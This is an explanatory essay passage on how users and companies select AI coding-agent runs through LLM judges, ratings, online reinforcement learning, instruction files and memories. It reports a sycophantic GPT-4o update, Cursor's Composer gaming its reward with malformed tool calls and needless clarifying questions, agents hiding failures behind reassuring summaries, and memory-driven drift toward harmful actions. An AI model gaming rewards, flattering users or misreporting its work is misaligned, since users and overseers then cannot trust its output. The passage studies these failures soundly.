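In December 2025, Cursor added a judge, a model that evaluates all the parallel runs when they finish, marks one as the best and explains its choice. According to a Cursor employee, the judge analyses the logic of each solution and explores the codebase to confirm that the solution is correct. It doesn't specifically optimise for the size of the change, coding style, architecture or cost. In its April 2026 redesign, Cursor moved to a parent agent that comments on the different results. The user can still pick one result, or ask the parent agent to merge parts of several into a single commit. That commit may include parts of a run that the user would have rejected as a whole.

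A judge that explores the codebase can penalise faults that the user would never have looked for. But if she always follows its advice, her gain depends on how well its preferences track quality, instead of how well hers do. Cognition argues in *Wave 14* that users are likely to be better judges of parallel results than any language model. The 37 conflicting pairs in DSArena are some evidence against this for correctness, subject to the reservations already given.

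Judges also favour surface features. In DSArena, they agreed with the user on about two thirds of pairs and picked the run with more tool calls 67.9 per cent of the time, compared with 60.6 per cent for users. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four judges compare summaries of news articles and other texts, and the longer one won about 74 per cent of decided pairs. Winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. Some of that preference may be reasonable, since a longer summary can cover more.

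Cursor doesn't appear to have published how often users follow the recommendation. Many users would probably accept the recommended run without comparing the runs much themselves, since programmers in Copilot Arena often took whichever completion came first.

### Whether comparing is worth the time

Many users doubt that running several agents on the same task is worthwhile. In *What's the point of multiple agents?*, a thread on Cursor's forum, one user gave a large plan to three models and got the best result from the model they already thought was best. Another objected that every extra agent adds a review session for each message, and preferred to spend the time improving the prompt. A member of Cursor's staff conceded that comparing models on the same task "has a narrow use case". One participant wanted to try out the running applications instead of reading the code of each. *BigCodeArena*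 (2025), a platform for comparing programs written by language models, already lets people do this before they vote.

These figures support the complaint about reviewing, since the fourth run adds only about 0.09 standard deviations of real quality but takes as long to review as the first. The table also assumes that the user judges four runs as carefully as two. If she judges four less carefully, and the correlation between her impression and real quality falls from 0.5 to 0.25, she gains 0.26 standard deviations, less than the 0.28 she would gain by comparing two runs carefully.

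The programmer Simon Willison had similar misgivings about running several agents at once, because the speed at which he could review their work limited how much he could use. In *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, Willison (2025) says he now runs agents in parallel anyway, but mainly for separate jobs that need little of his attention, such as research and small maintenance tasks. General figures on parallel work are therefore a poor guide to best-of-N. For instance, ten of the 14 developers interviewed for *ParallelPilot* (2026) had run several coding sessions at once more than 30 times, but the study recruited people with that experience and did not ask only about attempts at the same task.

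No company appears to have published the share of tasks for which users request several attempts. The 40,000 Windsurf votes come from the week after launch, when comparisons within its preset groups of models were free. Cognition says it deployed the feature to millions of users, so at most about 2 per cent of those users voted, even if each vote came from a different person. Some people do depend on such tools. After Cursor's redesign in April, one user wrote that their whole team was disappointed to lose the built-in interface for worktrees and best-of-N, and another said they had used Cursor specifically to get several proposals for a user interface.

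## Ratings and other feedback signals

The developer with the flaky test clicked the thumbs-up button after her third run. Neither a thumbs-up nor a thumbs-down would change anything in her project. A rating affects selection only if the company behind the agent acts on it. The resulting change may then reach every user, including the large majority who never rate anything.

### Who presses the button

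Developers hardly ever rate an AI assistant's responses while they work. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analysed nine weeks of logs from Cider Chat, an assistant in Google's internal code editor that shows thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons with each response. The 372 developers in the sample, who had each made more than ten requests, sent about 36,000 prompts and rated about 200 responses, or 0.6 per cent. Rating a response interrupts the work and brings the developer no immediate benefit.

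People report rating responses much more often than this. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, and 76 per cent said they had used the thumbs buttons. Just over half of those said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. The two studies don't strictly conflict, because the survey deliberately sought out people who had given feedback and one visit can contain many responses. Daily users were more likely to press the buttons. Among the 78 people who had used none of the feedback options, the most common reason was that they didn't know about them.

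A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records only a positive or negative mark on one response, sometimes with a comment. In 2023, ChatGPT also asked users who had regenerated an answer whether the new one was better, worse or the same. Users couldn't change a rating once they had submitted it. This is a drawback for agent work, because a developer may give a fix a thumbs-up and find out days later that it broke the login page. A thumbs-down on a long run also doesn't record which of several hundred steps went wrong.

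### Ratings inferred from behaviour

Because explicit ratings are rare, companies also infer satisfaction from what users do next. Nam and colleagues used a language model to label the sentiment of each prompt that followed a response. It found sentiment in about 8 per cent of all prompts (about 7 per cent negative and 1 per cent positive), more than 13 times the rate of explicit ratings. When two of the researchers labelled 150 prompts by hand, the model's label matched theirs 75 per cent of the time. The model had tended to label pasted error messages as anger, so the researchers added a step that separated these messages from the developer's own words.

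The pushback rate in the SWE-chat sessions was far higher, at 45.7 per cent of turns, because it includes corrections that show no sentiment.

Other inferred ratings come from the code itself. Cursor tracks a "Keep Rate", the share of an agent's proposed changes that remain in the user's code after fixed intervals, according to a summary by the software company ZenML. This measure covers many people who would never press a rating button. But code can survive because it is good, because nobody has looked at it, or because later work depends on it. If an agent skips a check and the code appears to work, the user has no reason to delete the code or complain, so both signals will look favourable.

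### When silence isn't random

Ratings are "missing not at random" if the chance that someone leaves a rating depends on how good the run was. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks, 800 of them well. Users rate 1 per cent of the good runs and 6 per cent of the bad ones, because annoyed users are more likely to click. The company receives 8 thumbs-up and 12 thumbs-down, a 40 per cent approval rate for an agent that succeeds 80 per cent of the time. With ten times as many tasks and ratings, approval would still be 40 per cent.

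The formula for retries gives the same answer when we substitute rating for accepting. The odds that a rated run is good are 4 × 1/6, or 2 to 3.

| Agent | Good runs in 1,000 | How users rate | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good agent, annoyed users rate more | 800 | 1% of good runs, 6% of bad | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| Poor agent, everyone rates equally | 400 | 2% of all runs | 8 | 12 | 40% |
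| Good agent that hides half its failures | 800 | 1% of runs that look good, 6% of runs that look bad | 9 | 6 | 60% |

The first two agents get identical ratings, so the company cannot tell them apart by rating. It could still compare two versions of its agent fairly if users' rating habits stayed the same and users could recognise a bad run. With the third agent, users often can't. It fails as often as the first, but half of its failures look like successes, so its approval is 60 per cent instead of 40. A company that chose between the first and third agents by approval would choose the third.

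Correcting for non-response requires outside information about who responds. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) tested several corrections on 10,232 chatbot answers that GPT-4 had already scored. The study counted about 62.5 per cent of the answers as satisfactory, then hid the scores and simulated users who were up to ten times as likely to rate an unsatisfactory answer as a satisfactory one. The plain average of the simulated ratings put the satisfactory share at 26 per cent, and a statistical model that allowed for differences between topics put it at only 36 per cent.

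Adding rough prior expectations about how often people rate good and bad answers brought the estimate to 55 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 38 to 72. In 50 repetitions with different simulated users, the interval always contained the true figure. But such intervals are much too wide to show whether this month's agent is slightly better than last month's. The correction also made the estimate worse when satisfied and dissatisfied users responded at the same rate and no correction was needed. In that case it was off by 12.5 points, compared with 2.5 for the plain average.

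The simulation also assumes that anyone who rates an answer rates it correctly. Correcting for users who don't rate would therefore not reveal the problem with the third agent in the table, whose users are mistaken about what they received.

Morandi and Viswanathan also cite a real deployment in which ratings indicated 34 per cent quality but the "recovered true quality" was 83 per cent. For rating frequency alone to explain this gap, dissatisfied users would have to rate about 9.5 times as often as satisfied ones. Their source is Gupta and Morandi (2025), *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization*, a defensive publication, which is a disclosure meant to stop others from patenting an idea. Its abstract gives neither figure and doesn't name the deployment.

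The 83 per cent figure is an estimate, and there is good reason to doubt its accuracy. When Morandi and Viswanathan tested the earlier publication's core method in their simulation, it underestimated the true quality by 26 points, and its interval excluded the true value in all 50 repetitions. The deployment could therefore have been even better than 83 per cent. Ratings may well have understated its quality, but by how much is uncertain.

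### What companies do with the signals

Many ratings probably have no effect. In *Turn user feedback on AI responses into evaluation datasets*, Langfuse says that at most teams a thumbs-down ends up in a dashboard and nobody looks at the conversation behind it. Langfuse sells software to solve this problem, so it has a reason to emphasize it. The guide recommends turning each negative rating into a test case that includes the answer the user should have received, and running every later version against all the cases collected so far.

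Larger companies sort complaints in bulk. Cursor classifies the weaknesses that ratings and comments reveal so that later models can address them, according to notes on a 2026 talk from the conference organiser AI Engineer. ZenML's *Scaling User Feedback Analysis with LLM-Powered Classification and Clustering* (2026) describes a system OpenAI built to combine message ratings with support tickets, social media posts and user behaviour. The system uses language models to classify the millions of items and look for emerging problems. Ratings used this way influence which faults get attention, but engineers still decide what to change.

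Ratings have a more direct effect in an A/B test, where a company gives two versions to different groups of users and compares the results. Like a user who picks a model, the company then accepts or rejects a version as a whole, including habits the ratings didn't cover. With thumbs ratings alone, detecting a difference as small as a rise in approval from 40 to 42 per cent would take roughly 9,500 ratings per version by the usual statistical standards. At Google, where users rate 0.6 per cent of responses, each version would need about 1.6 million responses.

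Companies can also change the model by training it on these signals. One run then influences later runs for people who never saw it, which provides the inheritance that a single retry lacks.

### Whether complaints improve the next answer

Two studies disagree about how much a model can learn from users' replies. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that feedback in these replies was plentiful but unreliable. They used two public collections of chats: LMSYS, from a site where people try out models, and WildChat, where people received free access in exchange for their logs. In 109 conversations they labelled by hand, more than half of the users' later messages contained feedback, most of it negative.

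Praise could be misleading. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average in both collections. In LMSYS, many came from users who were trying to get a model to break its safety rules and praised it when it complied. Training a model to produce answers like the praised ones would have reinforced its compliance with such requests.

Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini write new versions of answers that had drawn complaints, using either the original request alone or the request, the old answer and the complaint. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations per condition. The two models and two collections gave four comparisons on each of two benchmarks.

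Including the complaint helped in three of the four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, and made almost no difference in the fourth. On WildBench, which has longer and harder questions, it lowered the score in all four. Mistral-7B trained on WildChat had the largest drop, from 51.7 to 31.8. One possible reason is that WildBench questions spell out what the user wants, and training on complaints may teach a model to guess at unstated wishes instead of following the request closely.

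Part of the noise came from the method. The researchers used a language model to find complaints in the logs. In the hand-labelled conversations, it found only 36 per cent of the messages that contained feedback, and about 39 per cent of the messages it flagged contained no feedback.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) argues that the feedback is useful and that the usual way of measuring its effect hides this. The researchers started with answers to 500 hard questions, mostly in software and mathematics, and made 2,000 faulty versions by planting four kinds of fault, such as a reversed condition or a missing detail. Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, then revised every answer twice, once with simulated feedback that explained the fix and once without. The researchers also ran the comparison on 1,000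 cases of feedback from real conversations.

| Faults and reviser | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted, Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

On a subset of the planted faults, the study also tested feedback that said only that the answer was wrong, which is about as much as a thumbs-down conveys. This raised the larger model's rate from 86.3 to 89.7 per cent and the smaller model's from 49.2 to 59.5. A bare rejection helps a little when the model can try again, but a description of the fix helps about three times as much.

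Don-Yehiya and colleagues then had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge which revision was better. They used only cases where the revision made with feedback had fixed the fault and the one made without it had not, so the right choice should have been clear. For the planted faults, the judge chose the fixed answer 54.6 per cent of the time when Gemini 3 Flash had written the revisions, and 80.9 per cent when Qwen3-8B had. For the real complaints, the figures were 34 and 54 per cent. The judge could also declare a tie, so the remaining cases were not all votes for the unfixed answer. The researchers also found more changes of style in the revisions made without feedback, which may have affected the judge's choices.

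The evidence from the planted faults is firmer, because human annotators largely agreed with the automatic verdicts on whether a revision had fixed the fault (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). For the real complaints, kappa was only 0.24, so the 34 per cent figure depends on verdicts that people often disagreed with. The researchers had also removed 52 per cent of the real feedback because it reflected one user's wishes, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan, and wouldn't apply to everyone who asked the same question.

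Both studies can be right because they measure different things. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether a complaint helps repair the answer it is about, and it clearly does. Liu and colleagues tested whether complaints improve a model's answers to other people's questions, and found mixed results. Biased judging could explain some of the poor WildBench scores, which GPT-4 assigned, but this is a conjecture because Don-Yehiya and colleagues did no training. If Don-Yehiya and colleagues are right about judges, a company that uses a language model to screen possible improvements may discard repairs its users asked for and keep changes of style.

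### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

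OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, said the problem came from too much focus on short-term feedback. Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller explanation. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's responses and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. The scores combine several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT.

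A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal was often useful. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI says their feedback "likely" amplified the shift toward sycophancy. Its early assessment is that the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, although each change had looked beneficial when tested individually. Neither account reports a version trained without the thumbs signal, so the size of its contribution is unknown.

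OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The automated tests looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update rather than hold it back because of their impressions alone. It later called this the wrong decision.

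User approval therefore favoured agreeable answers both in training and in the test of the trained model. OpenAI's A/B tests draw on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so the test was subject to much of the bias it was meant to detect. A longer test might have done better, since users can enjoy flattery in one conversation but find it unsettling over several days. User feedback after the release also helped reveal the problem.

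OpenAI said it would revise how it uses feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. It also committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems such as deception, even when A/B tests look good, and to adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

### Cursor's training on live responses

Cursor trains on inferred ratings, and does so much faster. It began with Tab, the feature that predicts a programmer's next edit and lets her accept it with one key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

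0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore scores best if it makes a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. The version that Cursor released in September 2025 made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), provided that the model had as many opportunities to make them. Most of the gain came from making fewer unwelcome suggestions.

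In 2026, Cursor applied a similar method to Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor releases a version, collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with it, converts their responses into rewards and adjusts the model. If the new version passes a set of automated tests, Cursor releases it.

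In an A/B test, this training improved Composer 1.5 on all three published measures. The agent's edits persisted in users' code 2.28 per cent more, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response delays fell by 10.3 per cent. The gains are modest, and Cursor gives no sample size or margin of error. The first two measures are also inferred ratings of the same general kind as those used in training, so they don't independently show that the code was better.

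Composer also learned two ways to avoid penalties during training. One was to make incorrectly formatted tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor had been discarding examples with such calls from the training data. Under the Tab formula, for example, an attempt with a 10 per cent chance of acceptance has an expected reward of −0.15, while a discarded example carries no penalty. Cursor fixed the problem by counting incorrectly formatted calls as negative examples.

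The second trick was harder to distinguish from good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Users do want an agent to ask when a request is ambiguous. But the reward didn't penalize asking too many questions, and if it hadn't been changed, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

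Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more opportunities to exploit its reward, but argue that these exploits are harder to sustain than in a simulation. A model that cheats in a simulated test gets a higher score, whereas real users who need to get something done are less forgiving. They write that "each attempted reward hack essentially becomes a bug report" that Cursor can use to improve its training.

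This argument is reasonable for tricks that get in the user's way, because a broken tool call or a needless question delays the work and gives people a reason to complain or leave. But both tricks developed while real users were using the agent. Cursor had to fix how it converted users' behaviour into rewards, because their annoyance either wasn't in the training data or didn't count for enough.

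The argument is weaker for tricks that users don't notice, because it holds only if the reward truly captures what users want, a condition Jackson and colleagues state themselves. If an agent skips a check and writes a reassuring summary, the user may keep its edits and send Cursor no bug report, at least until something breaks. In the meantime, the training would count the run as a success.

Users now usually respond within an hour when Composer suggests an edit. Cursor expects agents to work longer in the background, while users return only every few hours to judge a complete outcome. It describes this feedback as less frequent but clearer. Each judgment will also cover many more steps that the user hasn't seen.

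## Keeping the settings, instructions and memories that worked

A company that trains on feedback changes the model for everyone, but a user can change her own later runs without any training by keeping part of a setup that seemed to work. The developer with the flaky test did this when she copied her extra line into the agent's instruction file. Her retries had got her one good fix, but the line would now affect every task she gave the agent in that project. In the long run, keeping a setup therefore matters more than picking a run, because it carries what worked into later runs, while a blind retry carries nothing over.

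### What carries over to the next run

The choice of model has the broadest effect because it applies to every step of every run. A resumed session carries over the most detail about a single task, including the agent's mistakes.

Instruction files, which the agent loads in every session, are usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found that 26.3 per cent of 22,854 popular, active code repositories had at least one of these files. Agents tend to follow them even when they shouldn't. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites an experiment by Xu and Wu in which Claude Code and Codex followed an out-of-date instruction file in about 90 per cent of their choices.

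Other things that users save are used in only some later runs. A saved prompt does nothing until the user pastes it in, and an agent normally loads a skill only when it seems relevant to the task. Memory entries are notes about past tasks or the user, and the agent's software usually retrieves only those that resemble the current task. Even a file in the project folder may go unread if the agent has to look for it. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites another experiment in which agents that got no reminder opened a policy file in only 12 of 347 runs.

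### How a small advantage compounds

Suppose again that an agent skips a check in 2 per cent of its runs, and that users are 1.5 times as likely to accept those runs. With no inheritance, every round starts from 2 per cent, and 3.0 per cent of accepted runs skip the check. With perfect inheritance, the odds that an accepted run skips the check are multiplied by 1.5 every round. After five rounds they are 2/98 × 1.5⁵, or about 0.155, which is a share of 13.4 per cent.

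Plant and animal breeders have a formula for the cases in between, which they call the breeder's equation:

response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is the gap between the average of the chosen parents and the average of the whole population. The response is how far the average moves in the next generation. Heritability is the fraction of the parents' advantage that their offspring share. If a farmer saves seed from plants 10 centimetres taller than average and heritability is 0.3, the next crop will be about 3 centimetres taller on average.

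In the first round of the example, the selection differential is 2.97 − 2, or 0.97 percentage points. With a heritability of 0.5, agents would skip the check in about 2.5 per cent of the next round's runs. The table repeats this calculation for five rounds.

| Heritability | Accepted runs that skip the check, round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 0.25 | 3.0% | 3.7% | 4.7% |
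| 0.5 | 3.0% | 4.6% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 3.0% | 6.4% | 13.4% |

Halving the heritability cuts the rise by more than half, because each later round then starts from a lower level. The figures are averages over many setups, calculated with heritability held constant. A supplier who replaces the model after the third round could change the heritability completely.

For agents, heritability depends on how much of the difference between runs comes from their setups rather than chance. If an agent skipped the check because of one unlikely token early in the run, keeping the instruction file won't carry that behaviour into later runs. In the flight-delay experiment, the choice among six pairings of model and agent software can account for at most about 16 per cent of the variance between runs. If one run scored 0.02 above average, further runs of the same pairing would beat the average by only about 0.003.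 These figures come from one task and six fairly similar pairings. A user who compared a strong model with a weak one would find a much higher heritability.

### Lucky setups

One good run is weak evidence that a setup is better than others. Suppose half of all setups succeed 50 per cent of the time and the other half 60 per cent. One success multiplies the odds of having the better kind by 60/50, which raises the probability from 50 per cent to about 55. A failure on the next task would multiply the odds by 40/50 and more than cancel the gain. Five successes in a row would raise the probability to only 71 per cent.

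A user would need roughly 390 runs of each setup to tell two such setups apart reliably, assuming the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference and 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found similarly by simulation that detecting a 10-point difference would take about 120 to 200 tasks, or 360 to 600 runs of each setup at the paper's three runs per task. Hardly any user will do that many runs to test one line in a text file.

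Users will therefore keep many setups that succeeded only by luck. A setup that makes no difference does little harm, but a user who keeps a setup keeps everything in it. A line that makes the agent more likely to skip checks can stay in a file for a long time because of an unrelated success.

The psychologist B. F. Skinner thought he had seen animals form habits by coincidence in much the same way. *"Superstition" in the Pigeon* (1948) describes hungry pigeons put into a cage where a feeder delivered food at regular intervals, whatever the bird did. Six of the eight birds developed distinct habits. One made two or three anticlockwise turns between feedings, and another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage. Skinner proposed that each bird repeated more often whatever it had happened to be doing when food arrived, and so was more likely to be doing it when food next came.

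Later researchers doubted the explanation. In 1971, John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag published the results of repeating the experiment with closer observation. Their birds behaved much more alike than coincidence would predict. Nearly all of them ended up pecking as the next feeding approached, including birds that had been doing something else during the early deliveries. Their more varied movements mostly came soon after a feeding, when the next one was furthest away, so the food could hardly have been rewarding those movements. In 1985, William Timberlake and Gary Lucas also concluded that the behaviour came largely from the way pigeons normally look for food.

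The arithmetic of lucky setups doesn't depend on Skinner's pigeons. But the criticism is a useful reminder that not every pointless line in an instruction file was kept because of a lucky success. Some lines are what any person or model tends to write. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) had agents generate instruction files with their built-in commands. All the files written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 99 per cent of those by GPT-5.2 contained an overview of the repository, but these overviews didn't help agents find the relevant files sooner. No user had kept them because of a past success, and the model makers' advice had recommended them.

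### Whether instruction files help

Gloaguen and colleagues mainly studied whether instruction files help agents complete tasks. They tested four coding agents on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of software issues, and on 138 new tasks from 12 less popular repositories whose developers had written their own instruction files. Agent-written files lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on the standard tasks and 2 points on the new ones. Developer-written files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant, but developer-written files did significantly better than agent-written files. Agent-written files increased costs by over 20 per cent on average, and developer-written files by up to 19 per cent.

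The files had little effect on success, even though agents mostly followed them. Agents used `uv`, a tool for managing Python projects, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files. Instructions to use a particular tool have very high heritability, because the behaviour appears in nearly every run that loads them and almost never otherwise. But the files affect success so little that users can learn almost nothing from a run's success about which lines to keep.

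Khatri also found no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex on 17 tasks. Claude passed in 55.6 per cent of runs with the full file in its instructions and 53.3 per cent without it. For Codex, the figures were 56.9 and 58.8 per cent. In the failed runs that came closest to passing, the agents had usually made a mistake in design or implementation that no fact about the repository would have prevented. In *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the pass rate was 49.8 per cent with publicly available rules and 50.2 per cent with none.

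In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding Agents*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Codex on 124 small code changes with and without the repository's AGENTS.md file. With the file, the median run took 29 per cent less time and produced 17 per cent less output, but the median total of tokens, including everything the agent read, was 1 per cent higher. They inspected a sample of 50 tasks to check that the agent had made a real attempt, but didn't test whether the code was correct. Their result is compatible with the higher costs that Gloaguen and colleagues measured, since the agents, tasks and measures all differed.

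Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, found that Claude Code succeeded more often when given rules, but luck may explain much of the result. They tested it on 58 tasks that it had solved in some attempts and failed in others. It solved 50.0 per cent without rules, and 7 to 14 percentage points more with each of seven sets of rules. Rule files drawn at random from GitHub did as well as a set the researchers had compiled by hand (63.8 per cent each), and rules meant for the wrong kind of programming did no worse than rules for the right kind. Zhang and colleagues suggest that simply having instructions makes the agent work more carefully.

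In a second experiment on the same 58 tasks, however, the agent solved 60.3 per cent with no rules. Against that baseline, the best rule sets would have gained 3.5 points and several would have done worse. The researchers' statistical argument depends on all seven sets beating the baseline, but a baseline that was low by chance would make all seven look good. The two identical no-rules setups also differed by ten points, as much as the good and mediocre setups in the example above.

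Zhang and colleagues then removed the rules in an 18-rule file one at a time. The agent did worse without any one of three prohibitions, such as the rule against refactoring unrelated code. It did better without any one of four positive instructions, such as the rule to follow the existing code style. The other eleven removals made no clear difference. With 35 tasks and 18 comparisons, this pattern is suggestive at best.

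A longer file isn't reliably better either. Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026), in *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, had agents write instruction files for five small Python libraries, using all 31 combinations of five kinds of instruction. Agents then rebuilt each library using only the file. Including every kind of instruction did not reliably produce better code. Much of the original work was lost, as only 13 per cent of GPT-5.4's versions passed all the original tests, and none of those by the smaller Gemma 4 did.

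Instruction files can still change how carefully an agent checks its work. The file for one repository in Khatri's study warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With this warning, Claude ran the full suite an average of 2.4 times per run instead of 3.7, and finished about 23 per cent sooner. It ran more targeted tests instead, which is sensible and presumably what the developers intended. The comparison covers only a handful of tasks, and Codex showed no such effect. But a user who sees only the result would notice the time saved and not the fewer full test runs, so she would have more reason to keep the warning than to question it.

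### Why rules accumulate

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) cites a survey of 99 practitioners in which 78 per cent said they had changed their rules to correct an agent's mistakes, most often by adding a prohibition. When a run goes well, the user has no reason to edit the rules file, so every line stays, whether or not it helped.

Most files grow as a result. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, tracked 247,694 instructions in 1,867 repositories. The number of instructions in a file rose by an average of 226 per cent over its history, and the median file ended with 39. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) counted 685 headings that developers had added for rules about what to do and what to avoid, and 145 that they had removed. However, *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites a study in which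 most files in Cursor's older `.cursorrules` format never changed after developers added them.

Chakrabarti found that people were less likely to delete older instructions. Under the fitted model, people would never delete about three quarters of all instructions except in wholesale rewrites. Chakrabarti attributes this to people forgetting why they added a line, so they can no longer tell whether it is safe to remove. Testing lines one at a time isn't enough, because two lines may do the same job, and each will look useless while the other is still there. Testing every combination of lines in a 39-line file would mean testing about 550 billion subsets.

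Chakrabarti found that a constant deletion rate fitted the data better than a statistical model in which useless lines are deleted early and only the good ones remain. People were also 1.33 times as likely to delete instructions they had written themselves as those written by others, which makes sense if they remember the reasons for their own better.

About two thirds of instruction losses came in rewrites that removed at least three quarters of a file. In 52 files that Chakrabarti followed through a first rewrite, the number of instructions then grew by 4.8 per cent per commit, compared with 2.8 per cent before. Such a rewrite stops many instructions from being passed on but does little to select the better ones, because it removes useful and useless lines together.

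Writing down the reason for each line seems to help keep instruction files short. Chakrabarti had language models maintain instruction files in artificial tasks where the smallest sufficient file was known. After 51 rounds, files without comments were 211 per cent larger than necessary. Files in which the model recorded its reasons were 1.4 per cent larger than necessary and met the same share of the hidden requirements. In real repositories, only 0.9 per cent of instructions came with a reason.

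Rules can also outlast the problem that prompted them. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi kept a log of 118 agent failures in a personal repository of notes and scripts, nearly all from a six-week period, and later replayed five of them on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each task ran three times with the original fix in place and three times without it. The agent finished four of the five tasks, and in three of those four the failure didn't return even without the fix. Three runs are too few to be sure the failure is gone, since one that occurs in one run in five would be absent from all three about half the time. But newer models probably make some old corrections unnecessary. The repository had no routine for retiring them, and Hassanzadeh Aliabadi pruned the rules only once.

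Professional developers of agents have a similar problem. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) cites a study in which Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran the same model inside 35 successive releases of agent software. Tokens used per task rose by more than 70 per cent, but the share of issues solved did not rise significantly.

### Memories of what satisfied people

A user normally chooses what to add to an instruction file, but many memory systems select what to store automatically. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, simulated a customer-service agent that recorded its past exchanges and the customers' ratings of them. They ran it for 100 rounds, testing it on the same ten requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much worse. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and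 received a high rating. It had learned from this the rule that refunds earn high ratings.

The agent had learned something that was probably true. Customers like refunds, and offering more of them may well have raised its ratings. But the business wanted satisfied customers without unwarranted refunds, and the ratings measured only satisfaction.

Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 test cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent a memory of past actions and feedback on them, then a new request for which the previously successful action was wrong. In one medical case, an agent with a record of successfully reassuring patients advised someone who had been shot to breathe deeply. Leading models of the time chose the harmful action in more than 60 per cent of cases, and never did so without the memory. Telling the agents to use memories only for reference reduced the average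 rate from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent. The researchers designed the memories to encourage a bad shortcut, so these figures don't show how often such memories arise in ordinary use.

Another of their experiments suggests that stored successes can affect traits that nobody was selecting for. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through ordinary software issues for three rounds and stored the strategies it extracted from its runs. In a separate safety test, it refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code before this work, but only 54.4 per cent with the strategies in its context. A user judging the agent by its bug fixes would have had no reason to suspect the change.

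In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured inheritance through memory more directly. They found that when a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output usually resembled the stored output too, whether or not that output was correct. An agent that copies a mistake may then store its own run, so later runs can copy the mistake too. The table shows how often three agents succeeded under different rules for what to store. One answered questions about patient records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network.

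| What the agent stored | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Nothing beyond its initial memory | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Runs that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
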